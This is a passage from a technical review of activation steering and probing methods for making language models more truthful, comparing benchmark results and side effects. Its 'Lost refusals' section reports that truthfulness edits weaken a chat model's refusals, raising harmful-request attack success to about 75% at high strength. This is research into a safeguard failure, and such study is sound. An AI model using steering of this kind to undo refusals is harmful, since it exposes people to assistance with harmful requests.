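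Neither comparison included TSV. Park and colleagues tested it on answers the models had written themselves, so the artifact from ready-made answers doesn't apply, though length and other surface differences might still help TSV. *TPA* (2025) did test it on RAGTruth. With Mistral-7B, TSV scored 0.797 and caught 55% of the hallucinations, while two other detectors scored 0.842 and 0.910.

Even the score of 0.797 may be partly due to the mix of tasks. In RAGTruth, 93% of Mistral-7B's descriptions of structured data contain hallucinations, compared with 38% of its answers to questions, so a detector could score well by recognising the task. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that a naive classifier scored 0.727 on Mistral-7B's answers and slightly outperformed SAPLMA on Llama-2-13B's, 0.809 to 0.803.

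A detector on activations is also worth building only if it adds to signals that are easier to obtain. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, first combined everything available from the output, including the text, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers. Adding activations then raised the AUROC by only about 0.004 when models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, and by 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The gain for identifiers was small partly because there was little room for improvement. With one model, knowing which identifier it had produced was already enough to reach an AUROC of 0.98.

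### Intervening only on risky answers

A detector can limit the harm an edit does to answers that were already right. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong, and an edit corrects 20% of wrong answers but spoils 10% of right ones. Applied to everything, the edit corrects 60 answers and spoils 70. Now suppose a detector flags 70% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Editing only the flagged answers corrects 42 and spoils 14, a net gain of 28. (This assumes that flagged answers respond to the edit like any others.)

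Recent methods for models that describe images work roughly this way. *HALMES* (2026) looks for unusual attention patterns just before a likely hallucination and turns on contrastive decoding only there. *ROT* (2026) edits an activation when it has drifted too far from its context, using the indicator

$$E = 2 - S_T - S_V$$

where $S_T$ and $S_V$ are the activation's cosine similarities to the text and the image. The paper describes $E$ as a trigger for intervention and not as a calibrated classifier, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the model is hallucinating.

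TSV is less convenient for this purpose because it needs a complete answer and a second pass through the model. A system would have to write the answer, check it and write it again. Mrykhin and Malykh's detector also works before the model starts to answer, and in eight of nine cases it beat a linear probe that had access to the finished answer.

### Why detecting an error doesn't correct it

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested detection and steering on the same seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. On 500 TriviaQA questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.671, lower than the 0.752 from the model's confidence in its answer. Adding the difference in means to the activations, at six strengths and in both directions, did not correct any wrong answers in any model.

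But they edited only one layer at one token position, whereas ITI edits many attention heads at every token. A result of exactly zero in all 42 combinations may also mean that the edit barely changed the answers.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a larger gap in a medical task, but steering did correct some errors. Qwen2.5-7B had to identify urgent cases among 400 patient descriptions. A probe separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, yet the model reported only 65 of the 144 urgent ones. The strongest steering recovered 19 of the 79 missed cases and lost 4 of the 65 that the model had caught. (Basu and colleagues call their vector a "truthfulness separator vector", but it is a difference in means, not Park and colleagues' trained vector.)

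The probe's score probably overstates how well the model's activations encoded urgency. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 urgent cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. Labeling a case urgent whenever a doctor wrote it would give an AUROC of about 0.83.

Even an accurate probe may respond to something that accompanies errors without causing them, such as an unfamiliar subject, and steering along the probe's direction wouldn't supply the missing fact. Correction also needs more information than detection. If a detector correctly flags a birthday as wrong, 364 other dates remain, and the direction that separates true from false answers in general doesn't necessarily favour the right one. Associated hallucinations are a further difficulty because their activations resemble those of correct answers.

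TSV's training gives no particular reason to expect that adding the vector during generation would make the model's answers truer. The loss falls as true answers move towards one prototype and hallucinated answers towards the other, so a vector could minimise it by making hallucinations easier to recognise without making them less likely.

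## Do the gains hold on other benchmarks and in other hands?

TruthX's largest gains are on TruthfulQA, which also supplied its training questions. Zhang and colleagues tested the same editor, without retraining it, on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and FACTOR, which tests whether a model gives the true continuation of a text a higher probability than altered versions. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

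| Benchmark | Unedited (%) | ITI (%) | TruthX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 54.90 | 57.83 | 59.60 |
| TriviaQA | 66.75 | 65.95 | 66.79 |
| FACTOR, news | 64.67 | 53.28 | 65.83 |
| FACTOR, expert | 64.83 | 51.69 | 65.25 |
| FACTOR, wiki | 56.95 | 43.82 | 57.18 |

All of these tests are multiple choice. TruthX gains an average of 1.3 points on them, mostly from Natural Questions, compared with 19.6 on TruthfulQA's MC1. It does no harm, whereas ITI loses 11 to 13 points on FACTOR.

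TruthX's gain on Natural Questions is probably too large to be chance. Li and colleagues made multiple-choice versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA for ITI, with 3,610 questions from each and false answers that GPT-4 wrote to sound plausible. If Zhang and colleagues used the same sets, TruthX got about 170 more questions right on Natural Questions and one or two more on TriviaQA. ITI's original tests on LLaMA-7B also showed a larger gain on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, so the difference may come from the datasets rather than from TruthX.

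A model that ranks supplied answers correctly may still write false ones. Wang and colleagues tested written answers with TruthFlow, their method for predicting a separate edit for each question. On TruthfulQA, it raised the share of truthful answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 52.3% to 64.8%. The gains were much smaller on other benchmarks: from 57.8% to 58.0% on Natural Questions, from 64.0% to 64.9% on TriviaQA, and from 36.74% to 36.82% on HaluEval. ITI lowered the share on these three benchmarks by 5 to 11 points.

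Wang and colleagues retuned the method for each dataset, setting the edit's strength to 4.3 on TruthfulQA, 1.5 on Natural Questions and 0.5 on the other two. They regard their results as strong evidence of transfer, but the results may show only that a weak edit changes little.

### Conflicting results for TruthX

Two later papers give much lower TruthfulQA scores for TruthX than the original does on the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. One is by the TruthFlow team, and the other is *REAL*, by Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different team from Zhang and colleagues.

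| Paper | Unedited, MC1 / MC2 | ITI, MC1 / MC2 | TruthX, MC1 / MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthX (Zhang and colleagues) | 34.64 / 51.31 | 34.64 / 51.55 | 54.22 / 73.90 |
| TruthFlow (Wang and colleagues) | 32.03 / 49.51 | 30.81 / 49.80 | 31.54 / 48.65 |
| REAL (Zhan and colleagues) | 28.52 / 43.40 | 32.80 / 51.70 | 31.54 / 48.65 |

The REAL paper's figures for TruthX and TruthFlow match the TruthFlow paper's to two decimal places, so Zhan and colleagues almost certainly copied them. The apparent 3-point gain in the last row comes from comparing one team's result with another team's baseline. That leaves one independent test of TruthX, in which it didn't improve multiple-choice scores.

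Chance can't explain a 20-point discrepancy. Wang and colleagues tested on 409 questions, where an MC1 near 32% has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The split of the questions can't easily explain the discrepancy either. Zhang and colleagues' two-fold validation covered all 817 questions. Wang and colleagues had no training code for TruthX, so they apparently ran the released editor. If the editor had been trained on some of their test questions, the overlap would have raised its score.

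Editing strength is a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues used a strength of 4.5 for multiple choice and 1.0 for written answers, and Wang and colleagues don't report what they used. If Wang and colleagues used 1.0 for everything, the edit may have been too weak to change how the model ranked the supplied answers. When Zhan and colleagues varied the strength of ITI on the same model, MC1 was 35.15% at a strength of 10 and 21.93% at 30, so the same method could look helpful or harmful depending on the strength.

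But strength alone probably doesn't explain the smaller gains, because the gain on written answers also shrank. TruthX raised the share of truthful answers from 49.39% to 56.23% in Wang and colleagues' test, compared with 36.96% to 72.95% in the original test, which used a strength of only 1.0.

The prompts differed too. Wang and colleagues told the model to be "a helpful, honest and concise assistant". Zhang and colleagues used the benchmark's standard format, which normally begins with several example questions and answers. TruthX's encoders learned from activations produced under one format and may work less well on those produced under another. If so, the editor would need retraining for each system prompt. Nobody seems to have varied the prompt and the strength separately, so the cause remains uncertain.

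The unedited model's MC1 also varies by 6 points across the three papers. Many gains reported for steering methods are no larger, so a gain means little unless the same team measured the edited and unedited models in the same way.

### Contrastive learning to choose attention heads

Zhan and colleagues' own method uses a contrastive loss in the strict sense, but only to decide which attention heads to edit. REAL works as follows:

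1. Record a head's output at the last token of true and false answers.
2. Train an autoencoder that compresses the output into eight pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest of 32 learned vectors. A supervised contrastive loss pulls the codes for answers of the same class together.
3. Train two small networks, one to predict the sequences of pieces that true answers produce and one to do the same for false answers.
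4. Score the head by how well the two networks' predictions separate held-out true and false answers.
5. Repeat for every head, and steer the 48 with the highest scores.

For each selected head, the edit is the ordinary difference in means $v$, scaled by the head's score $s$:

$$x \leftarrow x + \frac{s}{s_{\max}}\,\epsilon v$$

where $\epsilon$ is the overall strength and $s_{\max}$ is the highest score of any head. The table shows MC1 on TruthfulQA.

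| Model | Unedited (%) | ITI (%) | REAL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 25.46 | 27.42 | 34.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 26.89 | 32.90 | 39.29 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 28.52 | 32.80 | 36.97 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 35.38 | 35.01 | 38.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.56 | 36.71 | 42.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.53 | 30.72 | 45.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.21 | 24.48 | 44.43 |

The largest improvement Zhan and colleagues report, 81.5%, is relative to ITI on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where ITI had cut the score by 16 points. REAL scores 4 points higher than the unedited model there, and 3 to 12 points higher across the seven models. This makes REAL more consistent than ITI, but its largest gain is well below TruthX's 20 points.

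They suggest that ITI fails on the newer models because of grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their computations. But in Wang and colleagues' tests, ITI raised MC1 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B, which also use grouped-query attention, and lowered it in two Llama-2 models, which don't. A problem in adapting ITI's code to new models would explain the pattern at least as well.

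REAL also transferred better than TruthX or TruthFlow. Zhan and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on MQuAKE, whose questions require combining several facts, and CLUTRR, which asks how two people in a short story are related. They did not train on either benchmark. REAL raised the share of answers that exactly matched the reference from 20.95% to 36.40% on MQuAKE and from 38.00% to 51.33% on CLUTRR. ITI raised it less, to 30.40% and 47.00%.

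These are large gains, but it isn't obvious why a truthfulness vector should help a model work out family relationships. Exact matching also rewards answers in the expected form, so an edit that made the model reply more directly could raise the score without improving its reasoning. A comparison with random vectors would help separate the two effects.

Large gains on TruthfulQA don't require a contrastive loss on activations. LoFiT, which learns its steering vectors through preference training, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's MC1 to 59.56% in the same comparison, and using REAL to choose the attention heads added only 1.3 points. LoFiT also outperformed REAL on two other benchmarks, scoring 40.52% on MQuAKE and 59.78% on CLUTRR.

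### What a TruthfulQA score measures

TruthfulQA has 817 questions, which is enough to reliably detect a gain of 20 points but not one of 2. TruthFlow's MC1 gain on Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 32.03% to 34.47%, is 10 questions out of 409. The other 408 questions all went into training, which left none for choosing the layer and strength. If Wang and colleagues chose those settings by test score, part of such a small gain could be luck. Iter-AHMCL's choice of checkpoints has the same problem.

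TruthfulQA's training and test halves also share the same kinds of misconceptions, which may be why TruthFlow gained 12 points in truthfulness on the held-out questions but less than 1 point on every other dataset.

In the multiple-choice version, an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so longer answers tend to score lower. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a five-token answer would score about 0.03 and a ten-token answer about 0.001. An edit that makes long, careful sentences slightly more probable could therefore change the ranking without changing what the model represents as true.

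Multiple-choice scores can also fall while scores for written answers rise. When Wang and colleagues tested DoLa, the decoding method that contrasts two layers, MC1 fell in all six models, by up to 11 points, while True\*Info rose in four.

Scores for written answers depend heavily on the judge. The three papers scored the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat as follows.

| Paper | Judge | Truthful (%) | Informative (%) | True\*Info (%) |
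|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthX (Zhang and colleagues) | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | 36.96 | 86.29 | 31.90 |
| TruthFlow (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-4 | 49.39 | 90.22 | 44.56 |
| REAL (Zhan and colleagues) | GPT-5 mini | 33.27 | 5.27 | 1.75 |

The prompts also differed, but the gap in informativeness comes mainly from the instructions to the judges. Zhan and colleagues asked for substantial, concrete detail and told the judge to reject correct but terse replies. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of examples with replies as short as "notre dame" and "Harvard University", and the list rated "Harvard University" informative. Their judge still made odd decisions, such as rating "Nothing usually happens if you rub an old lamp" truthful but uninformative, although it fully answers the question.

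Under the strict judge, REAL raised True\*Info on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 17.24% to 32.11%, but nearly all of the gain came from more informative answers. Informativeness rose from 22.65% to 39.84%, while truthfulness rose only from 76.12% to 80.60%. If informativeness had stayed the same, the combined score would have reached just 18.3%.

OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-3 models that the original judges were based on, so researchers can't score new methods exactly as Zhang and colleagues did. Comparing scores across papers can be badly misleading. The unedited Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scores 74.39% on True\*Info in the TruthFlow paper, higher than the 63.26% that the TruthX paper reports for the same model after editing.

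Non-answers also complicate the results, because "I have no comment" counts as truthful. Zhang and colleagues found that ITI gave this reply to 187 of 817 questions, Truth Forest to 144 and TruthX to 87. If the judge accepted all of these replies as truthful, they make up about 55% of ITI's truthful answers but only 15% of TruthX's. So TruthX's gain on written answers mostly doesn't come from declining to reply.

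Shortcuts in the answer choices also limit what a score can show. TurnTrout's decision tree, which did not use the questions, scored well above TruthX's 54.22% and LoFiT's 59.56%. The TruthX, TruthFlow and REAL papers all use the original version of the benchmark, not the two-option version released in response. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on them. A high score before editing could then partly reflect memorization, and an edit could raise the score by making the memorized answers easier to retrieve.

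TruthfulQA also does not test whether an answer is faithful to a source. Huang recommends separately measuring faithfulness, factual correctness, informativeness and the share of questions answered.

Zhan and colleagues used REAL's scores to choose which layers of Llama-3-8B to steer on NQSwap, where a passage contradicts what the model has learned. They steered the model towards either the passage or its own memory. Answers that followed the passage rose from 42.69% to 80.17%, and answers that followed memory rose from 26.63% to 49.33%. An earlier method with a different choice of layers had already reached 77.69% and 47.51%, so the contrastive selection added about 2 points. Steering can control which source a model uses, but it doesn't identify which source is reliable.

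### Random directions

Researchers can check whether a gain comes from the chosen direction, rather than from disturbing the model in general, by adding a random vector of the same length to the same layers and tokens and tuning its strength just as carefully. They can then subtract the random vector's gain from the chosen direction's gain to see how much the direction itself contributes.

Such a vector is almost always close to right angles with the truth direction, and *Beyond Forgetting* gives a bound on the exceptions. If $v$ is a fixed unit vector in $d$ dimensions and $u$ is a random one, then

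$$P\left(|u \cdot v| > \epsilon\right) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{(d-1)\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the chance that their cosine similarity exceeds 0.06 in either direction is at most about 1 in 800.

*Beyond Forgetting* studies unlearning, which trains a model to lose hazardous knowledge. Training moves the activations for texts on biology and computer security towards a target vector, while keeping those for Wikipedia text where they were. Earlier work used a random target. *Beyond Forgetting* also tries the direction of a truth probe trained on half of TruthfulQA.

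| Model and target | MC1 (%) | MC2 (%) | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, before training | 39.0 | 55.0 | 47.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, random vector | 38.4 | 55.9 | 49.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, truth vector | 44.9 | 62.3 | 47.7 |
| Mistral-7B, before training | 28.2 | 42.6 | 40.6 |
| Mistral-7B, random vector | 28.6 | 42.9 | 40.4 |
| Mistral-7B, truth vector | 34.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |

Only the truth vector clearly raised the multiple-choice scores. A second version of the training removed each activation's component along a vector. Doing this with the truth vector cut Zephyr's MC1 to 26.1% and Mistral's to 24.1%, while doing it with a random vector again changed little.

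On Zephyr, the random vector raised BLEU by 2.5 points and the truth vector by only 0.7. Without the random vector as a control, one might have read the truth vector's small gain as evidence of greater truthfulness.

This study changed the model's weights, so it doesn't show what a random vector would do during generation. The closest evidence comes from ITI, where random directions barely changed LLaMA-7B's True\*Info, and from the random codes in TruthX's ablations. TruthFlow and REAL mainly compare their results with other methods, not random vectors. To rule out features that accompany truth, such as negation, as the explanation, researchers would also need to compare the direction with vectors for those features.

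### Random noise in contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding did much worse under the same kind of control. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, studied models that describe images. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model once on the image and once on a noisy copy, then lowers the scores of tokens that the noisy copy makes more likely. Self-introspective decoding (SID) instead keeps only the least informative parts of the image for the second run. Both methods also exclude tokens that have a low probability in the normal run.

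Bendre and colleagues replaced the difference between the two runs with random numbers that had the same average and spread, and kept the exclusion rule. They then measured the share of 500 captions that mentioned an object not in the image. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results were:

| Decoding method | Captions with a hallucinated object (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 |
| VCD | 57.2 |
| Random noise matched to VCD | 51.4 |
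| SID | 51.8 |
| Random noise matched to SID | 51.5 |
| Sampling with the exclusion rule alone | 53.4 |
| Always choosing the most probable token | 50.0 |

With 500 captions, differences of two or three points could be chance, and there is no clear reason why noise should do better than the exclusion rule alone. But neither contrastive method did better than noise, and always choosing the most probable token gave the lowest rate. That was also true of the two other models tested. Much of the benefit seems to come from making token choice less random, which the exclusion rule does by itself.

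On POPE, the yes-or-no test about objects in images, Bendre and colleagues added the same constant to the score for "yes" on all 9,000 questions. Although a constant contains no information about the images, the best one gave an accuracy of 86.86%, higher than ordinary greedy decoding (85.49%) and all three contrastive methods they tested. VCD moved 96.5% of the wrong "yes" answers further towards "yes".

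These methods change output probabilities, so their results aren't evidence against contrastive learning on activations, but the test with a constant would be useful there too. Before Jiang and colleagues trained LLaVA with hallucinated captions, the model answered "yes" to nearly every POPE question. A constant shift towards "no" might have produced part of the improvement, and checking this would take very little work.

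### Models and tasks not yet covered

The TruthfulQA results for TruthX, TruthFlow and REAL come from models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. Within that range, gains don't clearly shrink as models improve. TruthFlow raised True\*Info by 15 points for Gemma-2-9B and 13 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but by only 2 and 5 for two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct that already scored 70% or more. Llama-2-13B-Chat gained only 1 point, even though it started at 52.79%.

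Two methods from 2026 report better truthfulness than earlier steering. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, adjust the edit to the activation they find at each layer:

$$u = (\beta^* - v \cdot z)\,Kv$$

Here $z$ is the activation, $v$ is the difference in means scaled to length 1, $\beta^*$ is the target position along $v$, and the matrix $K$ accounts for how later layers carry the change forward. Ignoring $K$, if the target is 3, an activation at 1 moves forward by 2, while one at 3.5 moves back by 0.5. This may help because different questions need different strengths.

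Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, multiply the activation by a large random matrix $A$, apply a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, add the difference in means $d$ computed in this larger space, and then reverse the first two steps:

$$x \leftarrow A^{+}\sigma^{-1}\left(\sigma(Ax) + \alpha d\right)$$

where $A^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $A$ and $\alpha$ is the strength. Like TruthX, this computes a difference in means in a different space from the original activations. But nobody trains the space, so a direct comparison would be a good test of how much TruthX's contrastive losses contribute.

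The evidence has a significant gap for larger models. Steering has raised honesty scores in Llama-3.3-70B, but a more honest model isn't necessarily more accurate. Evidence is also missing for reasoning models, where the benefit might be smaller. In the largest models Calderon and colleagues tested, reasoning before answering removed more than half of the failures to recall stored facts, which leaves fewer errors for an edit to correct. An edit applied at every token would also act on thousands of intermediate steps, and its effects could build up.

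Most of the evidence also concerns short answers. Wang and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, and CASAL's transfer tests used short factual questions. A biography or a medical summary may contain dozens of claims, some that the model usually gets right and others that it doesn't. A fixed edit would act on all of them in the same way, and a single verdict on the whole answer wouldn't show which claims the edit had corrected and which it had made wrong.

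## Where do these interventions damage general capability?

An edit that makes a model more accurate about superstitions can also make it worse at arithmetic, less fluent or more willing to help with a crime. Researchers most often check for damage with MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost all its knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing.

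### Edits that are too strong

Skifstad and colleagues measured truthfulness and MMLU for several steering methods. They tuned each method for its main task and for varied, non-repetitive text without using MMLU, so the MMLU scores show any resulting loss of general capability. Each cell gives True\*Info and then MMLU, in percent. A-LQR is their own method, and ODESteer is another recent one.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
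|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 48.6 / 51.9 | 46.2 / 64.7 | 53.2 / 78.8 | 55.3 / 82.8 |
| ITI | 47.5 / 54.0 | 53.2 / 67.2 | 57.0 / 79.0 | 53.2 / 83.0 |
| Activation Addition | 59.0 / 35.3 | 59.1 / 46.6 | 55.9 / 61.0 | not reported |
| ODESteer | 63.5 / 52.9 | 62.4 / 59.6 | 71.6 / 78.1 | not reported |
| A-LQR | 67.8 / 48.8 | 63.6 / 65.0 | 76.3 / 71.7 | 84.7 / 75.4 |

Activation Addition lowers MMLU scores by 17 to 18 points, or by 18 to 19 points when its vector is meant to reduce toxic language instead. Since the drop is nearly the same for both vectors, it probably comes from the size of the edit.

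A-LQR lowers MMLU scores by about 7 points in the two Qwen models, where it also improves truthfulness the most. When the same method reduces toxicity in those models, MMLU changes by less than 1 point. So either the truth direction overlaps with something the models use to answer MMLU questions, or improving truthfulness needed a stronger intervention. Truthfulness can improve without such a large loss, since ODESteer raises True\*Info by 18 points on Qwen-2.5-14B and lowers MMLU by less than 1.

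The obvious remedy is to limit the size of the edit, and A-LQR's objective already penalises large edits. But the user chooses where along the truth direction the activation should end up, and a distant target needs a large edit however efficient the method is. In AntiPaSTO, Clark limits changes in next-token probability, which constrains the output more directly, but the method still flipped 47% of the control answers on one model.

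Editing many layers can be as harmful as editing one layer too strongly. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested contrastive activation addition for reducing toxicity. Adding the vector at every layer of Gemma-2-2B cut MMLU from 53.0% to 26.9%, close to guessing. In DeepSeek-7B, it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.5 to over 1,000. Adding it only at Gemma's middle layer lowered MMLU by just 1.5 points but didn't reduce toxicity.

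### Directions estimated from too few examples

Those vectors were computed from 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. When they were computed from 1,024 of each, the same edit at every layer left Gemma's MMLU at 46.4%. Much of the damage therefore came from a poor estimate of the direction.

Suppose an activation has $d$ numbers, each with a standard deviation of about $\sigma$, and researchers average $n$ examples of each class. Sampling noise in the difference in means then has an expected squared length of

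$$\mathbb{E}\lVert \text{noise} \rVert^2 = \frac{2d\sigma^2}{n}$$

With 4,096-dimensional activations, the noise in the estimated vector is about $16\sigma$ long with 32 examples and about $2.8\sigma$ long with 1,024. If the true difference were $5\sigma$ long, the estimated vector's cosine similarity to it would be about 0.3 with 32 examples and 0.87 with 1,024. The noise also lies mostly along directions in which activations vary a lot, and the model probably uses many of those directions for other purposes.

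Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar effect in edits for truthfulness. They compared Lin-AcT, an earlier method, with their own, LinEAS. Both stretch and shift each number $z$ in an activation:

$$z \leftarrow \omega z + b$$

Lin-AcT and LinEAS fit $\omega$ and $b$ so that the values for false answers end up distributed like the values for true ones. For example, if a number takes the values 1, 2 and 4 on false answers and 2, 3 and 5 on true ones, adding 1 makes the two sets match. This isn't contrastive learning in the strict sense, because nothing pushes the classes apart. Lin-AcT fits each layer separately, while LinEAS trains the maps for all layers together to account for their effects on one another.

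The table gives MC1, MC2 and MMLU, in percent.

| Edit and number of samples | Qwen-7B | Qwen-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8 / 52.1 / 74.3 | 30.2 / 43.7 / 61.0 | 21.2 / 33.1 / 53.0 |
| Lin-AcT, 32 | 32.2 / 47.7 / 59.2 | 27.2 / 42.6 / 32.1 | 24.9 / 41.0 / 27.6 |
| Lin-AcT, 1,024 | 42.6 / 58.9 / 73.8 | 32.9 / 47.2 / 60.2 | 25.7 / 39.7 / 51.4 |
| LinEAS, 32 | 40.1 / 55.7 / 73.9 | 32.3 / 46.1 / 60.3 | 24.2 / 38.1 / 52.1 |

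With 32 samples, Lin-AcT ruined two of the three models and lowered the third's MMLU score by 15 points. With the same number of samples, LinEAS lowered MMLU scores by at most 1 point. With 1,024 samples, Lin-AcT did little harm and improved TruthfulQA scores more than LinEAS did, so LinEAS's joint training seems to help mainly when data are scarce.

The ruined Gemma model has the highest MC2 of any version of Gemma in the table. TruthfulQA has about 3.2 true and 4.1 false answers per question, so a model that spread its probability evenly would have an MC2 of roughly 44%. Unedited Gemma scores well below that because it assigns high probability to popular misconceptions, so damage alone could raise its score. The MC1 results also fit this explanation, since Lin-AcT with 32 samples moved all three models towards the 22% to 25% expected from guessing, raising Gemma's score and lowering those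 of both Qwen models. A weak model's gain on TruthfulQA may therefore be a sign of damage, and a second benchmark is needed to check.

Editing fewer activations may also limit the damage to general capability. In their toxicity experiments, Rodríguez and colleagues added a penalty that leaves most activations unchanged. Editing about 1% of activations reduced toxicity in Qwen-7B about as much as editing all of them, and the MMLU score improved slightly. They didn't use this penalty in their truthfulness experiment.

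### Truthful answers without content

A model can avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer. The shares of informative answers that Zhang and colleagues report for Llama-2-7B-Chat imply 182 uninformative answers with ITI and 84 with TruthX. These numbers nearly match the counts of "I have no comment" (187 and 87), so this reply probably accounts for almost all the uninformative answers. The unedited model gave 112 uninformative answers, so ITI made the model less informative, while TruthX made it more informative.

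The reply comes partly from the test itself, because TruthfulQA's standard prompt includes it as an example answer to a nonsense question. With a different prompt, an edited model might hedge differently, and a count of stock phrases would miss those hedges.

A combined score can hide a drop in informative answers. Activation Addition raised Gemma-2-2B's share of truthful answers from 50.6% to 67.9% and lowered its share of informative answers from 96.1% to 86.8%, yet the combined True\*Info score still rose by 10 points. One remedy, used in CASAL, is to make abstention depend on whether the model can answer correctly, but CASAL also loses some correct answers.

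### Directions that also carry meaning or style

An edit can also change features that lie near the truth direction. Zhang and colleagues gave TruthX a separate semantic space to prevent this. To test the separation, they edited Llama-2-7B-Chat along the direction learned in each space and measured the perplexity of the answers under the unedited model. Edits in the semantic space produced many answers with very high perplexity, containing repeated or strange tokens, while edits in the truthful space affected perplexity much less.

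This is good evidence that TruthX keeps the text fluent, but it is little evidence about other abilities. Low perplexity only means that the text is predictable under the unedited model, and a fluent false sentence can be predictable too. Fluency and knowledge also don't always change together. In Skifstad and colleagues' toxicity tests, A-LQR raised perplexity for Gemma-2-2B from 9.0 to 12.3, while its MMLU score fell by only 1 point.

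Style is harder to separate from truth. In *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025) steered Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat to answer in the style of Shakespeare or of the Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They found that some attention heads distinguish both style and truth, and that the style and truth directions overlap more in these heads than in others. Steering these heads towards a style can therefore also make the model's answers less truthful.

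Their method, StyliTruth, removes the overlap. Let the columns of $V$ be the main style directions in a head, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. StyliTruth replaces a truth direction $t$ with

$$t' = t - VV^\top t$$

If the only style direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the truth direction is (1, 0), the truth direction's component along style is (0.36, 0.48). Subtracting it leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to the style direction but a fifth shorter than the original truth direction.

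Shen and colleagues argue that removing $K$ style directions from a space of $d$ dimensions should remove only about $K/d$ of the truth signal, which is almost nothing. But that estimate assumes that truth and style are unrelated, and StyliTruth applies the subtraction in the heads where they are related. Making the truth and style directions orthogonal within one head also doesn't guarantee that they affect the output independently, since later layers combine the two edits nonlinearly.

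The subtraction did help. In the Chinese test, 50% of StyliTruth's answers were both truthful and informative with the subtraction, compared with 32% without it. Judging by the scores, the test probably had only 72 questions, so this would be 36 answers against 23. Shen and colleagues don't report the unedited model's score, so the size of the original loss is unknown. One answer they present as a success repeats a misconception. Asked what medieval scholars thought about the shape of the Earth, the model replies in Shakespearean English that they generally believed it was flat.

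### Lost refusals

Edits for truthfulness can weaken a chat model's training to refuse harmful requests. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, applied ITI and TruthX to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and StrongReject. Both edits raised the attack success rate, the share of responses that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

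They then looked for a single direction with the same effect by training a rank-1 LoRA adapter on false answers to TruthfulQA questions. Such an adapter can only add multiples of one vector, so reversing its sign should steer the model towards truth. The table shows the results at increasing strengths of the reversed vector.

| Strength | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | AdvBench attacks that succeed (%) | StrongReject attacks that succeed (%) |
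|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 13.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 20.2 | 27.9 | 40.9 |
| 4 | 23.0 | 68.7 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 26.1 | 74.8 | 66.5 |

Up to a strength of 2, the edit is fairly safe but hardly improves truthfulness. At a strength of 3, accuracy is 6 points above the starting level, but about a third of attacks succeed. Limiting the edit's strength would therefore protect refusals mainly by giving up the accuracy gain.

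The comparison has no random vector of the same length and no test of general ability, so it's unclear whether steering towards truth specifically weakens refusals or whether any disturbance this large would. At strength 5, steering may simply have undone much of the model's later training.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a more specific explanation: some attention heads contribute to both false answers and refusals. They switched off one head at a time and measured how far the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers fell. If the wrong answer's log-probability falls by 0.5 and the right one's by 0.1, the 0.4 difference suggests that the head was supporting the wrong answer. They repeated this with refusals and harmful replies, and found considerable overlap between the heads that support false answers and those that support refusals. Interfering with the top 20 overlapping heads made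 many more attacks succeed.

That last result shows that the heads matter for refusing. The overlap is weaker evidence, because in both analyses the model had to choose between options labelled A and B. A head that only helps select a letter could look important in both.

Training a model to say "I don't know" might have the opposite effect on safety and strengthen refusals, since Itai and colleagues found that the directions for abstaining and refusing overlap slightly. For the same reason, steering a model to give a fuller or more direct answer may weaken refusals. Safety tests should therefore use harmful requests for methods that steer towards truth, and harmless but sensitive questions for abstention methods.

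### Side effects of changing the weights

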